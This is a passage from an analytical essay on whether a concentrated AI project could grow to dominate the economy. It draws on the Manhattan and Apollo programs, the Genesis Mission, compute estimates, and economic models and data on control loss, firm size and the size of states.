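Still, concentration seems to have worked in these programs when everyone could recognize the engineering goal and a single funder wanted it badly. Groves could judge every plant by whether it brought a working bomb closer, but a planner choosing between more hospitals and more railways has no such test. This suggests that concentration would help a dominant AI project more if its goal were to build the most capable system than if it were to run most of the world's businesses. Building that system is somewhat like Apollo,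 at least while developers agree on how to measure capability, whereas running those businesses is much more like OGAS.

This evidence comes from three programs that people remember because of how they ended. Other large state efforts had clear goals and fell short. President Nixon began a national campaign against cancer in 1971, and cancer is still a leading cause of death. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government program begun in 1982 to build a new type of computer for AI, did not produce the commercial machines its planners had hoped for. To estimate how often concentration works, a researcher would have to list all such projects before looking at their results.

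### Proposals for an AI project on the same scale (2024–2026)

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, made a new Manhattan Project its first recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all twelve commissioners approved, called for a program to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain. To do this, the commission asked for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a priority rating that would put the program's orders ahead of other customers'. Neither step would merge the companies or make them share their models.

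Others envisioned a more tightly organized project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that by around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) discusses who should own, fund and guard such a project, and claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If that is true, a national project would face Groves's dilemma from its first day, because stricter compartmentalization might hinder spies but would also slow the research.

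The Genesis Mission is the official program that most openly invokes the Manhattan Project. President Trump's order of November 24, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, data and AI models for science, and to list at least twenty challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

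That goal has little of the clarity that Stine found in Manhattan and Apollo. The first year produced 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that they came from more than 5,000 proposals and cover all fifty states. At the event it covered, Darío Gil, the mission's director, and the heads of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single outcome. Townhall's opinion piece *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argues for giving Genesis one goal, a cure for cancer before the end of Trump's term. That would make the goal much clearer, but the 1971 campaign against cancer is a reason to doubt that a clear goal would be enough.

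The Genesis Mission is also short of money. After a year, about fifteen federal agencies had committed more than \$5 billion, and industry had promised another \$2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for \$1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and Gil told FedScoop that a lack of funding was limiting the mission. He disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to the mission in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributing companies, which still compete with one another outside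 the mission.

In October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under four senior officials. In his statement, which RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026) reprints in full, he asks them to coordinate the federal government's work on AI and mentions neither a laboratory nor a budget. Ackerman (2026) wants the state to go much further and calls for public ownership in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. Adam Thierer argues against state control or ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

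Critics of the Manhattan comparison tend to focus on who holds power. Tooze, in an Arabic-language column titled *AI Is Not the New "Manhattan Project"*, points out that the state ran the bomb project, while today's main actors are businesspeople with large conflicts of interest. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks the nuclear analogy misdirects policy in several ways but is useful as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals.

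In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what a full-scale version could do. They assume that the American government starts the project, pools private companies' chips and spends as large a share of GDP as Manhattan or Apollo did at their peaks. Manhattan's share, 0.4%, would come to about \$122 billion a year. The money and other help committed to Genesis in its first year totals roughly a sixteenth of that.

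For their main calculation they take 0.8% of GDP, or \$244 billion a year for three years. They suppose that 80% of the money buys hardware, that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, and that a single training run then uses all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their top speed. The total number of arithmetic operations is

$$0.8 \times (1 + 1.3 + 1.3^2) \times (2.44 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29}$$

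Here $2.2 \times 10^{10}$ is the number of operations per second that a dollar spent on hardware bought in 2025, $8.64 \times 10^{6}$ is the seconds in 100 days, and the final 2 allows for faster, less precise arithmetic. Berg and Ho also made a separate estimate from the trend in Nvidia's sales, and got the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and about $3 \times 10^{29}$ operations. Their headline figure is $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computing that went into GPT-4. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average, and they think the government could supply it.

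The 0.8% is the peak share for all of NASA; Stine's figure for Apollo alone is 0.4%. With that share, the first calculation gives about $6 \times 10^{28}$ operations, still nearly 3,000 times GPT-4's total. The choice of share matters less than it seems, because \$244 billion a year is roughly what Berg and Ho expected American companies to spend on Nvidia's hardware anyway. A government could contribute by pooling this hardware, which alone would give the largest project four to five times the computing it would otherwise have.

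Their estimate deals mainly with physical limits and assumes strong political support. They warn that very large training runs need trial runs first, and that more money can't always shorten these. But the calculation leaves out the losses from making rival companies share their chips, code and staff. If pooling multiplies the largest project's computing by four or five, the merger would have to waste more than three quarters of what it pools to leave the project worse off.

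## Models of how control is lost as an organization grows (1967–1985)

Estimating how much a merged AI project would waste requires a model in which waste depends on size. Williamson (1967) proposed the best-known one in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*. He started from experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture, each working from the previous person's version. In one series, a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat by the eighteenth copy. The people in these chains were often satisfied that they had dropped only unimportant details. Orders pass down a similar chain in a large firm and reports pass back up it, so Williamson expected each added layer of managers to lose more of the message.

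Williamson identified limited attention as a second source of loss. A chief executive who is already fully occupied can follow a new division only by giving up detail about the old ones. He called the combined effect of the two sources control loss, and stressed that it occurs even when subordinates' objectives are "perfectly consonant" with those of their superiors. Control loss is therefore partly a communication cost, though conflicting goals make it worse.

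### Williamson's model

Think of the firm as a pyramid with $n$ layers. One person at the top directs $s$ people, each of them directs $s$ more, and so on down. The bottom layer has $s^{n-1}$ production workers, and everyone above them is a manager. At each step down, subordinates carry out a fraction $a$ of what their superior intended, so $a$ measures the fidelity of one layer. After $n-1$ steps a share $a^{n-1}$ survives, and the firm's output is

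$$Q = a^{n-1}s^{n-1} = (as)^{n-1}$$

Pay rises by a factor $b$ with each layer up. If a production worker earns $w$, the wage bill is

$$w\sum_{i=1}^{n} s^{i-1}b^{\,n-i} = w\,\frac{s^n-b^n}{s-b} \approx \frac{w s^n}{s-b}$$

where $i$ counts layers from the top, and the approximation works because $b^n$ is tiny next to $s^n$. Each new layer multiplies the wage bill by $s$ but multiplies output by only $as$. As long as $a$ is below 1, wages grow faster than output and must eventually overtake it.

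Let $P$ be the net price, which is what the firm receives for a unit after paying for materials. Profit is then

$$\Pi(n) = P(as)^{n-1} - \frac{w s^n}{s-b}$$

Treating $n$ as a continuous number and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best number of layers, $n^*$:

$$a^{\,n^*-1} = \frac{w}{P}\cdot\frac{s}{s-b}\cdot\frac{\ln s}{\ln (as)}$$

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee 2009), a survey of this literature, solves the same condition for $n^*$. The left side is the share of the top manager's intentions that reaches the shop floor. On the right, $w/P$ is the production wage relative to the net price, and $s/(s-b)$ is the markup for paying managers as well as workers. Together they give the share at which the firm just breaks even. The last term is slightly above 1 because the owner should stop adding layers a little before profit disappears.

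Suppose each manager directs ten people, pay rises by half with each layer, and the production wage is 0.3 of the net price. Managers then add about 18% to the wage bill, and the firm breaks even when about 35% of the top's intentions survive. The best size depends on fidelity as follows:

| Fidelity per layer ($a$) | Best $n$ from the formula | Whole layers | People in the firm | Share of intentions that survives |
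|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 5 | 11,111 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 10.4 | 10 | About 1.1 billion | 39% |
| 0.99 | 104.2 | 104 | About $10^{103}$ | 36% |

At a fidelity of 0.8, the firm is an ordinary large company. At 0.9, it would employ about three in ten of the world's workers, and at 0.99 it would need more people than there are atoms in the observable universe. The staff grows this fast because halving the loss per layer roughly doubles the number of layers the firm can support, and each layer multiplies the staff by ten.

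With the same figures, the best size for a firm is seven layers and about 1.1 million people only if fidelity is between roughly 0.844 and 0.864. Firms ten times smaller or larger are best at values just outside that range. Nobody can measure fidelity that precisely, so the model can be fitted to almost any size of firm after the fact but can't predict where a new kind of organization would stop growing. If an AI project lost 1% per layer where a human firm loses 15% or 20%, Williamson's formula would set no practical limit on its size.

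### The assumptions behind the result

The enormous firms in the table depend above all on the assumption of a constant price. A firm with a billion workers must sell each unit of output for as much as a firm with ten thousand. If fidelity is perfect but the price falls by a tenth whenever output grows tenfold, then with a span of ten, each added layer lowers the price by a tenth, and revenue is $P(0.9s)^{n-1}$. A firm with a constant price and a fidelity of 0.9 has the same revenue, so a shortage of customers has the same effect in this equation as a loss of control. The best number of layers is again about ten.

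Williamson also held wages constant, although a firm that tried to hire a billion people would surely drive them up. An AI project would face a similar problem when buying chips and electricity. He assumed that orders pass through every layer, but people in real organizations sometimes skip layers, as John Houbolt did when he wrote to NASA's associate administrator about the lunar lander.

In a second version of the model, Williamson let fidelity $a$ fall as a manager's span of control $s$ widened, with $a = e^{-ks^2}$. A firm can then improve fidelity by giving each manager fewer people, but it needs more layers to reach the same number of workers. In this version, larger firms have more layers and narrower spans, though Mookherjee thinks this result depends on the function Williamson chose.

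In both versions, Williamson assumed control loss rather than deriving it from something more basic. Researchers have since tested his ideas on real firms; for example, Canbäck did so in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size* (2002).

### The dispute over whether control loss limits size

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, attribute loss of control to shirking rather than garbled messages. Workers in their model know what to do but prefer not to work. A supervisor divides his time equally among his subordinates and has some chance of finding out how much each has worked. Workers he checks lose pay for any time they spent idle, while the rest get full pay. Supervisors are just as inclined to shirk, so they need supervision too.

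Idleness need not accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose an owner could earn 1 unit a week working alone, or could manage ten workers who each work 90% of the time, produce 0.9 and cost 0.6 in expected wages. Managing them leaves her a profit of 3. If she turns these ten into supervisors, who still work only 90% of the time, she can give each nine subordinates instead of ten, which keeps a worker's chance of being caught idling the same. The 90 production workers make 81, the hundred employees cost 60, and profit rises to 21. With one more layer, there are 810 production workers and profit is 183.

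The owner can add layers of supervisors indefinitely. A lazy supervisor slightly narrows the firm's span of control, but by no more at the twentieth layer than at the first. Calvo and Wellisz proved that profit grows without limit whenever managing one group pays better than working alone.

They found an exception when workers know in advance when they will be watched. Workers then work only during those hours, so each hour of work requires an hour of supervision, and each hour of supervision requires another from the layer above. The number of hours in the owner's week therefore limits the size of the whole firm. Unpredictable checks remove this limit, because workers who might be watched at any moment also work during many hours when nobody is watching.

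Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller objected in 1980 to the way errors accumulate in Williamson's model. They described the message reaching each layer as a multiple of the message sent from above, plus a new error, and argued that good monitoring could keep the multiple below 1. Old errors would then shrink at each layer, and an organization could grow indefinitely without becoming less efficient. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, reject this, arguing that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. The algebra partly supports them, because a multiple below 1 shrinks the original message along with the errors. With a multiple of 0.9, only about 35% of the original message is left after ten layers.

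Still, people can correct errors in a copy if they can check it against the original or have the sender repeat it. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that messages with enough redundancy can cross a noisy channel with as few errors as one likes, provided the sender does not exceed a certain rate. Computers pass files through long chains of machines without errors building up.

Exact copying removes only part of the loss, though. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn divide each handover into formulating a message, sending it, receiving it and remembering it. Computers have nearly solved the problem of sending, and they can store the text exactly. But a manager who condenses fifty reports into one page must still leave out most of their contents, and she may omit the fact her superior most needed.

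Camacho and White replied to Calvo and Wellisz in *A Note on Loss of Control and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1981), and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn regard the reply as a mathematical refutation. But in a survey written almost thirty years after the exchange, Mookherjee sets out Calvo and Wellisz's proof and reports that later economists extended the result to more realistic cases, including one in which the owner cannot watch supervisors at all and judges them by what their workers produce. The worked example above also holds under its assumptions, so the more useful disagreement is about which assumptions fit real organizations.

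Patacconi (2005), in *Optimal Coordination in Hierarchies*, separates models of lost information, such as Williamson's, from models of shirking, such as Calvo and Wellisz's. This distinction does much to resolve the dispute, since a firm might be able to contain shirking at every layer by the same means and still lose information at each one. It also weakens the argument that AI copies could escape limits on size because they share one set of goals and would not shirk. Shirking does not limit the size of the firm in Calvo and Wellisz's model, and the loss of information that does limit it in Williamson's model would remain.

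Patacconi's own model supports the same conclusion. All the managers in it pursue the organization's objective, but their subordinates duplicate one another's work unless the managers spend time dividing it up. That time is also a loss to the organization, and it is best spent near the top, where one manager's planning affects more of the organization.

Agency costs limit firm size in some models. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational diseconomies of scale*, built a model in which employees use private information to extract extra pay. The owner can recover some of it only by distorting their incentives, and the costs of running the hierarchy limit the firm's size. Yingyi Qian (1994) also derived a limit, by assuming that the effort of every manager in the chain multiplies the firm's revenue. Mookherjee points out that Qian left this effect unexplained, since a supervisor's effort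 should matter only through the people he supervises. Mookherjee also discusses collusion, in which workers bribe their supervisor to hide what he has seen. He thinks it probably helps explain why larger organizations are less productive, but it limits firm size in only some models.

van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn make a much stronger claim than Williamson did. They simulated a manager and a completely honest worker who exchange slightly garbled messages over 100 rounds of decisions. If the manager's picture of events is poor, she asks worse questions, gets worse answers, and knows even less the next time. Control collapsed in eight of the ten runs they report, and in the other two when they ran the simulation for longer. They infer that every organization must become uncontrollable eventually, even when nobody in it is selfish and its surroundings never change.

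There are good reasons to doubt this. In their first version, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and control did not collapse. It collapsed only after they raised the quality of the questions to the power 1.2, to reflect experiments in which people distorted messages more when the messages made less sense to them. The simulation has only two members, so if it is right, organizations fail because of their age, and small ones fail too.

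### Why a merged firm cannot simply leave its parts alone

All of these models assume that someone directs or monitors every part of the firm. An owner could avoid much of the expense of this supervision by buying a well-run company and letting it run as before. Williamson examined this possibility in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), and economists call the problem he found the puzzle of selective intervention.

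Suppose two companies merge, and headquarters lets each run exactly as before, stepping in only when doing so would raise their combined profit. The merged firm would do at least as well as the two separate companies, and sometimes better. The same reasoning applies to a merger with a third company, and a fourth, until one firm owns everything. If a firm can always imitate the market internally and sometimes improve on it, organizing inside the firm should never cost more than using the market. Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, describes Coase's rule about when firms replace markets as a tautology, and this puzzle shows why the rule is not enough on its own.

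Williamson's answer was that headquarters cannot make a believable promise to leave the parts alone. Before the merger, the head of the second company owned it and kept its profits. Afterwards headquarters might promise her the same profits, but it now owns the machines and keeps the accounts. She has a reason to run the machines hard and skimp on maintenance, because the new owner will bear the damage. Headquarters can reduce her promised profit by charging her division for overheads or changing the price at which it sells to its sister division. Because each side can foresee what the other might do, she works less hard for a reward she may not get, and headquarters begins to inspect her maintenance, which is the interference it had promised to avoid.

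Courts will enforce a supply contract between two companies but seldom settle a quarrel between two divisions of one company, so managers take such quarrels to headquarters and spend time lobbying it. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts later called the resulting losses influence costs.

Even small losses of this kind can make a merger fail. For example, suppose two companies each earned \$100 million a year and well-chosen interventions would add \$10 million to their combined profit. If weaker incentives cost each division 6% of its original profit, the merged firm would earn \$198 million, \$2 million less than the companies earned separately. The merger pays only if that loss stays below 5%.

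If Williamson is right, a holding company that keeps the power to direct its firms when it matters cannot easily convince their managers that it will leave them alone. An owner can preserve the managers' incentives by giving up that power, but it is then hard to call the owner dominant.

Most of this explanation is about agency costs. Division heads who wanted exactly what headquarters wanted would not need to own their profits to work hard, so the explanation might not solve the puzzle for AI managers with shared goals. However, headquarters would still have to find out when stepping in would help. That requires the local knowledge that Hayek thought a center could not easily collect, and it uses the limited attention that Williamson described in 1967.

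### Two limits from computing

Computer engineers met related problems in dividing work among machines, which have no interests of their own. Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, was answering colleagues who thought the future lay in linking many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed went to managing data, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. This work seemed to be sequential, with each step waiting for the one before. Amdahl thought a specialized system might halve the share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. This overhead alone would keep a parallel machine from running more than five to seven times as fast as a sequential one.

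His article contains no equations, but engineers now express the argument as Amdahl's law. If a share $f$ of a job is sequential and $N$ processors divide the rest perfectly, the job runs faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{f + (1-f)/N}$$

A job that needs 100 hours on one processor, 20 of them sequential, takes 28 hours on ten processors, a speedup of 3.6. A hundred processors finish it in 20.8 hours, a speedup of 4.8, and the speedup can never exceed 5 however many are added. The formula leaves out the overhead of coordinating the processors, which Amdahl also considered. He estimated that two processors sharing a memory would need about 2.2 times the hardware of one but deliver only about 1.8 times the performance, because they would sometimes have to wait for each other.

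The ceiling applies to a job of fixed size. A job with the same 20 sequential hours but 8,000 hours of divisible work would take one processor 8,020 hours and a hundred processors 100 hours, making the hundred about 80 times as fast. Amdahl's law would therefore limit an AI project more if it needed one particular result quickly than if it could use its extra machines to attempt many more things. The trial runs that Berg and Ho say must come before a very large training run are a sequential step of this sort.

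Under Amdahl's law, an extra processor may achieve almost nothing but never makes a job take longer, whereas adding people to a project can delay it. Fred Brooks managed the development of the operating system for IBM's System/360 and added programmers when the work fell behind, which he later decided had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what people now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification, but he gave several reasons why adding people can cause delays. New programmers have to learn the project from people who are already busy with it, some tasks can't be divided among more people, and each member of a larger team has more colleagues to keep informed.

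In a team of $n$ people where everyone must talk to everyone else, the number of links is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Five people have 10 links, ten have 45 and a hundred have 4,950. The time these links take can reverse the gains from growth. Suppose everyone works 40 hours a week and spends half an hour of it talking with each colleague. The team's useful hours come to $n\,[40 - 0.5(n-1)]$. A team of 20 gets 610 useful hours a week and a team of 40 gets 820, but a team of 60 gets only 630, and a team of 81 gets none because talking takes up the whole week.

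A hierarchy avoids most of these links. Everyone except the person at the top has one superior, so an organization of $n$ people needs only $n-1$ links. The firm of 11,111 people in Williamson's model has 11,110, compared with nearly 62 million if everyone had to talk to everyone else. But most messages have to travel further. Two production workers in different main branches of that firm can reach each other only through the top, which takes four steps up and four down. If each step preserves 80% of a message, about 17% of it arrives. Managers can link the two workers directly, but they first have to know which of the 62 million possible links are worth having.

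## What the data show about large firms and states (1977–2026)

Few researchers have tried to measure whether the costs in these models hold back real firms. In the most direct attempt, Canbäck collected data on 784 American manufacturers with sales above \$500 million, with 1998 as the base year. He tested whether the four problems Williamson attributed to large firms made them grow more slowly or earn less.

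### A test on 784 manufacturers

Company accounts do not record alienation or garbled reports, so for each cost Canbäck used a measurable proxy that should vary with it. Many firms did not publish all the figures he needed.

| Cost of size | Proxy | Firms with data | Effect on growth | Effect on profitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation | Labor cost per employee | 146 | −0.14 (1.4) | −0.09 (0.7) |
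| Insulated senior managers | Officers' years with the firm; age of the firm | 163; 638 | −0.61 (3.3) | −0.46 (1.2) |
| Weak incentives | Research and development (R&D) spending as a share of sales | 489 | −0.06 (0.7) | −0.37 (2.7) |
| Distorted communication | Number of hierarchical levels | 386 | +0.09 (1.1) | −0.16 (1.0) |

The −0.61 means that a firm one standard deviation more insular than average grew 0.61 standard deviations more slowly, with the other factors in the model held constant. The number in brackets is the effect divided by its standard error, and by convention researchers rule out chance only when it is above 1.96. Only two of the eight effects pass: firms with insulated managers grew more slowly, and firms with weak incentives earned less.

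Canbäck himself reads the results more favorably. He counts the first three costs as confirmed, although alienation is significant only at the looser 10% level. He calls the result for communication inconclusive because its p-value is 21%, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about one time in five even if extra levels did no harm. This makes his study hard to apply to AI. Of these costs, communication is the one that AI copies with shared goals would still have, but he could not detect it, and his two clearest effects are both agency costs.

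Even those two effects have other explanations. Old firms often sell old products, so a steelmaker founded in 1900 may grow more slowly than a chip designer founded in 1980 even if its managers are open-minded. Research spending reduces the profit a firm reports that year, so a firm that spends heavily on research can look less profitable without having an incentive problem. The model also fits the data poorly. Its chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch between the two, is 9.25 times its degrees of freedom, and researchers usually want a ratio of 5 at most.

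Data from a single year can also hide the effect of coordination costs on firm size. Suppose a well-run firm can manage 100,000 people before its costs rise, and a badly run one only 10,000. If each grows only to its limit, a researcher comparing them will find the large firm doing as well as the small one, even though coordination costs set the size of both. The weak result for communication therefore doesn't prove that communication cost is harmless. To test that, a researcher would have to study firms that grew for some reason other than good management.

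### Sizes that luck could produce

Axtell (2001), in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes*, found no bunching around particular sizes among all tax-paying American firms. The probability that a firm had more than $s$ employees was roughly proportional to $1/s$, an example of Zipf's law, so about a tenth as many firms had more than 1,000 employees as had more than 100. We might expect bunching if coordination costs gave firms one best size, or even one for each industry.

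Luck can produce the same pattern. Suppose that every firm, whatever its size, has a one in three chance of doubling each year and a two in three chance of halving. On average its size stays the same, because $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 2+\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=1$. Suppose also that no firm can shrink below one employee. If $n(s)$ is the number of firms of size $s$, the numbers settle down once as many firms double from $s$ to $2s$ as halve from $2s$ to $s$:

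$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,n(s)=\tfrac{2}{3}\,n(2s), \qquad n(2s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\,n(s)$$

The number of firms halves with each doubling of size, a pattern called Zipf's law. Firms in this example have no best size and no coordination costs, and the largest firm is the luckiest. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2008) gives the general argument that the law emerges approximately whenever percentage growth does not depend on size, average size stays constant, and something stops small firms from shrinking to nothing.

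Under Zipf's law the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third is a third of its size, and so on. With $N$ firms, the largest has a share of

$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1N}\approx\frac{1}{\ln N+0.58}$$

which is about 6% for five million firms. Pure luck would therefore leave the largest firm far short of half the economy, so the absence of a dominant firm is not in itself evidence of a cost that rises with size.

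The largest American firms are smaller than even Zipf's law predicts. Axtell's preprint, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed*, sorts the firms of 1997 into size classes, each covering sizes about three times as large as the one before. Under Zipf's law, each class should hold about a third as many firms as the one before. There were 610 firms with roughly 10,000 to 30,000 employees, which implies about 23 firms with 266,000 to 797,000 employees and about 11 larger still, but there were six firms in that range and none above it.

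*On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (Kondo, Lewis and Stella, 2018) used confidential Census records and better statistical methods than Axtell's. It found that a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, fits better than any version of Zipf's law, even for most ranges of very large firms. A lognormal distribution has fewer very large firms than Zipf's law predicts. Coordination costs, antitrust law or limited demand could explain the difference, but so could random growth, which produces a lognormal distribution when nothing keeps small firms from shrinking further.

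Luck is also an incomplete explanation. Axtell objected in the preprint that models of random growth contain no economic variables, and in *Firm Sizes* (2006) he found that firms in a standard version fluctuate quite differently from real ones. The assumption that growth does not depend on size also needs explaining. If coordination costs rose steeply over the range of sizes we observe, large firms would grow much more slowly than small ones. Studies since the 1980s have found that small firms that survive grow somewhat faster than large ones, which is consistent with a mild disadvantage to being large but not with a hard limit on size.

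### A century of larger firms

Newer data contradict the older studies that led Canbäck to think American industry had hardly become more concentrated since the early twentieth century. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, digitized the size tables that the American tax authority has published since 1918. Between 1931 and 2018, the largest 1% of corporations by assets increased their share of corporate assets from 70% to 97%, and the largest 0.1% increased theirs from 47% to 88%. The top 1% by sales increased their share of sales from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Concentration rose mostly before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and mostly afterwards in services and in retail and wholesale trade.

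The number of American corporations rose from about 463,000 in 1930 to 5.8 million in 2010, so the top 0.1% grew from about 460 firms to about 5,800. To check whether this growth explains their result, Kwon and colleagues followed a fixed number of firms and found a similar trend. For example, the hundred largest manufacturers held around 20% of manufacturing assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s.

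But the trend seems to be weaker among the very largest firms. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of only the twenty or so largest firms tend to find a smaller rise in concentration, and in Canbäck's figures the 200 largest non-financial companies' share of assets fell from about 57% in 1933 to about 40% in 1994. The advantage of being large may have grown without any increase in the advantage of being gigantic. A dominant AI project would have to be gigantic, so the century of rising concentration is good evidence against a fixed limit on the size of large firms in general, but weaker evidence that one of them could absorb the rest.

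Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann (2026), in *Business Concentration around the World*, studied ten market economies and found increases in the concentration of sales, profits and capital similar to those in the United States. Where they had sales figures, the top 1% of firms' share of sales typically rose from about 50% in the 1950s to about 80% in the 2010s. By contrast, they found that the largest 1% of firms by headcount employed roughly half of all workers throughout the twentieth century. NBER's *Long-Run Evolution of the Size Distribution of Businesses* puts this employment share between about 50% and 60% in the United States from 1980 to 2020, while in France it fell from near 65% to about 55%.

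A rough calculation shows how large the change was. With half of sales and half of workers, the top 1% sell as much per worker as everyone else. With 80% of sales and half of workers, they sell four times as much:

$$\frac{0.8/0.5}{0.2/0.5}=4$$

The firms with the most sales are not always those with the most workers, so the true ratio will differ. Ma and colleagues suggest that large firms have grown by automating, since they can best afford the initial cost. In retail and wholesale trade, which offered less scope for automation, the concentration of employment rose almost as much as that of sales.

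This leaves some support for Canbäck's idea that firms are limited by the number of people they can manage. If he is right, an AI project might escape the limit by adding chips rather than staff. However, the figures would look the same if large firms could manage more people but found machines cheaper. Any such limit also changes over time. Canbäck noted that no American business had more than a million employees when he did his research, but Walmart now has about 2.1 million and Amazon more than 1.5 million.

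Information technology is a plausible cause of the growth. In a 2021 draft of their paper, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration rose most in the industries and periods in which firms invested most in research and information technology. BFI's *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), a research summary from the University of Chicago, also links rising concentration to higher fixed operating costs. James Bessen reported in 2020 that American industries that relied more on software built in-house had become more concentrated. A retailer that writes a good stock-control system for one shop can run it in a thousand, which raises its fixed costs and cuts the cost of directing each extra shop. Both changes increase a firm's best size, and figures on concentration don't show which mattered more. Large firms may also buy more technology because they are large.

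Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to continue this trend. In their model, AI leads to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they consider the early evidence largely consistent with that. But the evidence mostly concerns older software, so it is weak evidence about firms whose managers are AI systems.

### What limits the size of states

Each state has also stayed well short of half of world output. The best-known economic theories explain this by something other than the difficulty of governing from a distant capital, which people sometimes blame.

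In *A Theory of the Size and Shape of Nations* (1977), David Friedman proposed that borders tend to settle where they give rulers the most tax revenue after collection costs. The best size for a state depends on what its rulers tax. Suppose a trade route carries $100-T$ wagons when the tolls along it add up to $T$. One ruler who controls the whole route charges 50 and collects 2,500. If two rulers each control half and set their tolls separately, each charges about 33, traffic falls to about 33 wagons, and together they collect about 2,200. With five rulers, the total is about 1,400. Taxes on trade therefore favor large states. Land can't move, so a small state can tax it as well as a large one. Workers can leave, so rulers who tax labor gain from borders that follow language and culture, because such borders make leaving harder.

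Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore described a different trade-off in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A larger country spreads the cost of an army or a legal system over more taxpayers, but its citizens want more varied things from the government and all get the same one. In their model people live evenly spread along a line, and those who live further apart also differ more in what they want. Each country has a government at its midpoint. If a government costs $K$ whatever the country's size, and each unit of distance from it costs a citizen $h$, then in a country of length $s$ the average citizen bears a cost of

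$$\frac{K}{s}+\frac{hs}{4}$$

because the average distance to the midpoint is $s/4$. The cheapest size is $2\sqrt{K/h}$. When citizens decide the borders by voting, countries in the basic model end up about 30% smaller than this, because people near the edge pay full taxes for a government that suits them badly.

Free trade makes small countries more viable because their firms can sell to a large market. The United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 as trade has opened up, which fits the theory. But most of the new members were former colonies, and their independence also had other causes.

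The formula has the same shape as a firm's average-cost curve, but its rising term comes from disagreement among the people the state serves, not from control loss. Alesina and Spolaore's country would still have a best size even if every official carried out every order perfectly. The theory implies that dictators who can ignore their people's wishes will create larger states than voters would choose. Better coordination among AI copies would therefore not remove this limit on a project that governed people, and ignoring their wishes would remove it only until they left or rebelled.

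### Coordination costs against the other explanations

Law has stopped other firms besides Standard Oil. An antitrust settlement broke up AT&T, the American telephone company, in 1984, when it had about a million employees. But law explains the general pattern less well, because concentration rose in countries with quite different competition policies. Those policies did not hold large firms to a fixed share, although concentration might have risen further without them.

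Limited demand explains more, because a firm that has filled its own industry has to enter others to keep growing. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated in 1995 that diversified American firms were worth 13% to 15% less than comparable single-business firms put together. José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia showed in 2002 that much of this gap disappears after allowing for the kinds of firms that choose to diversify, so it can't all be read as a coordination cost. Rivalry is hard to separate from either limited demand or coordination costs, because a firm that coordinates badly first loses customers to its rivals. By the arithmetic of Zipf's law, luck alone would keep the largest of several million firms to a few percent of the economy.

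Coordination costs probably slow some large firms, and the evidence is better for agency costs than for communication costs. But nobody has shown that coordination costs are the main reason no firm dominates, and the record is evidence against a fixed limit on firm size. Coordination costs may still set a limit that rises as technology improves. If so, the size of today's largest firms is a poor guide to how large an AI project could become.

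## The argument is applied to AI (2008–2019)

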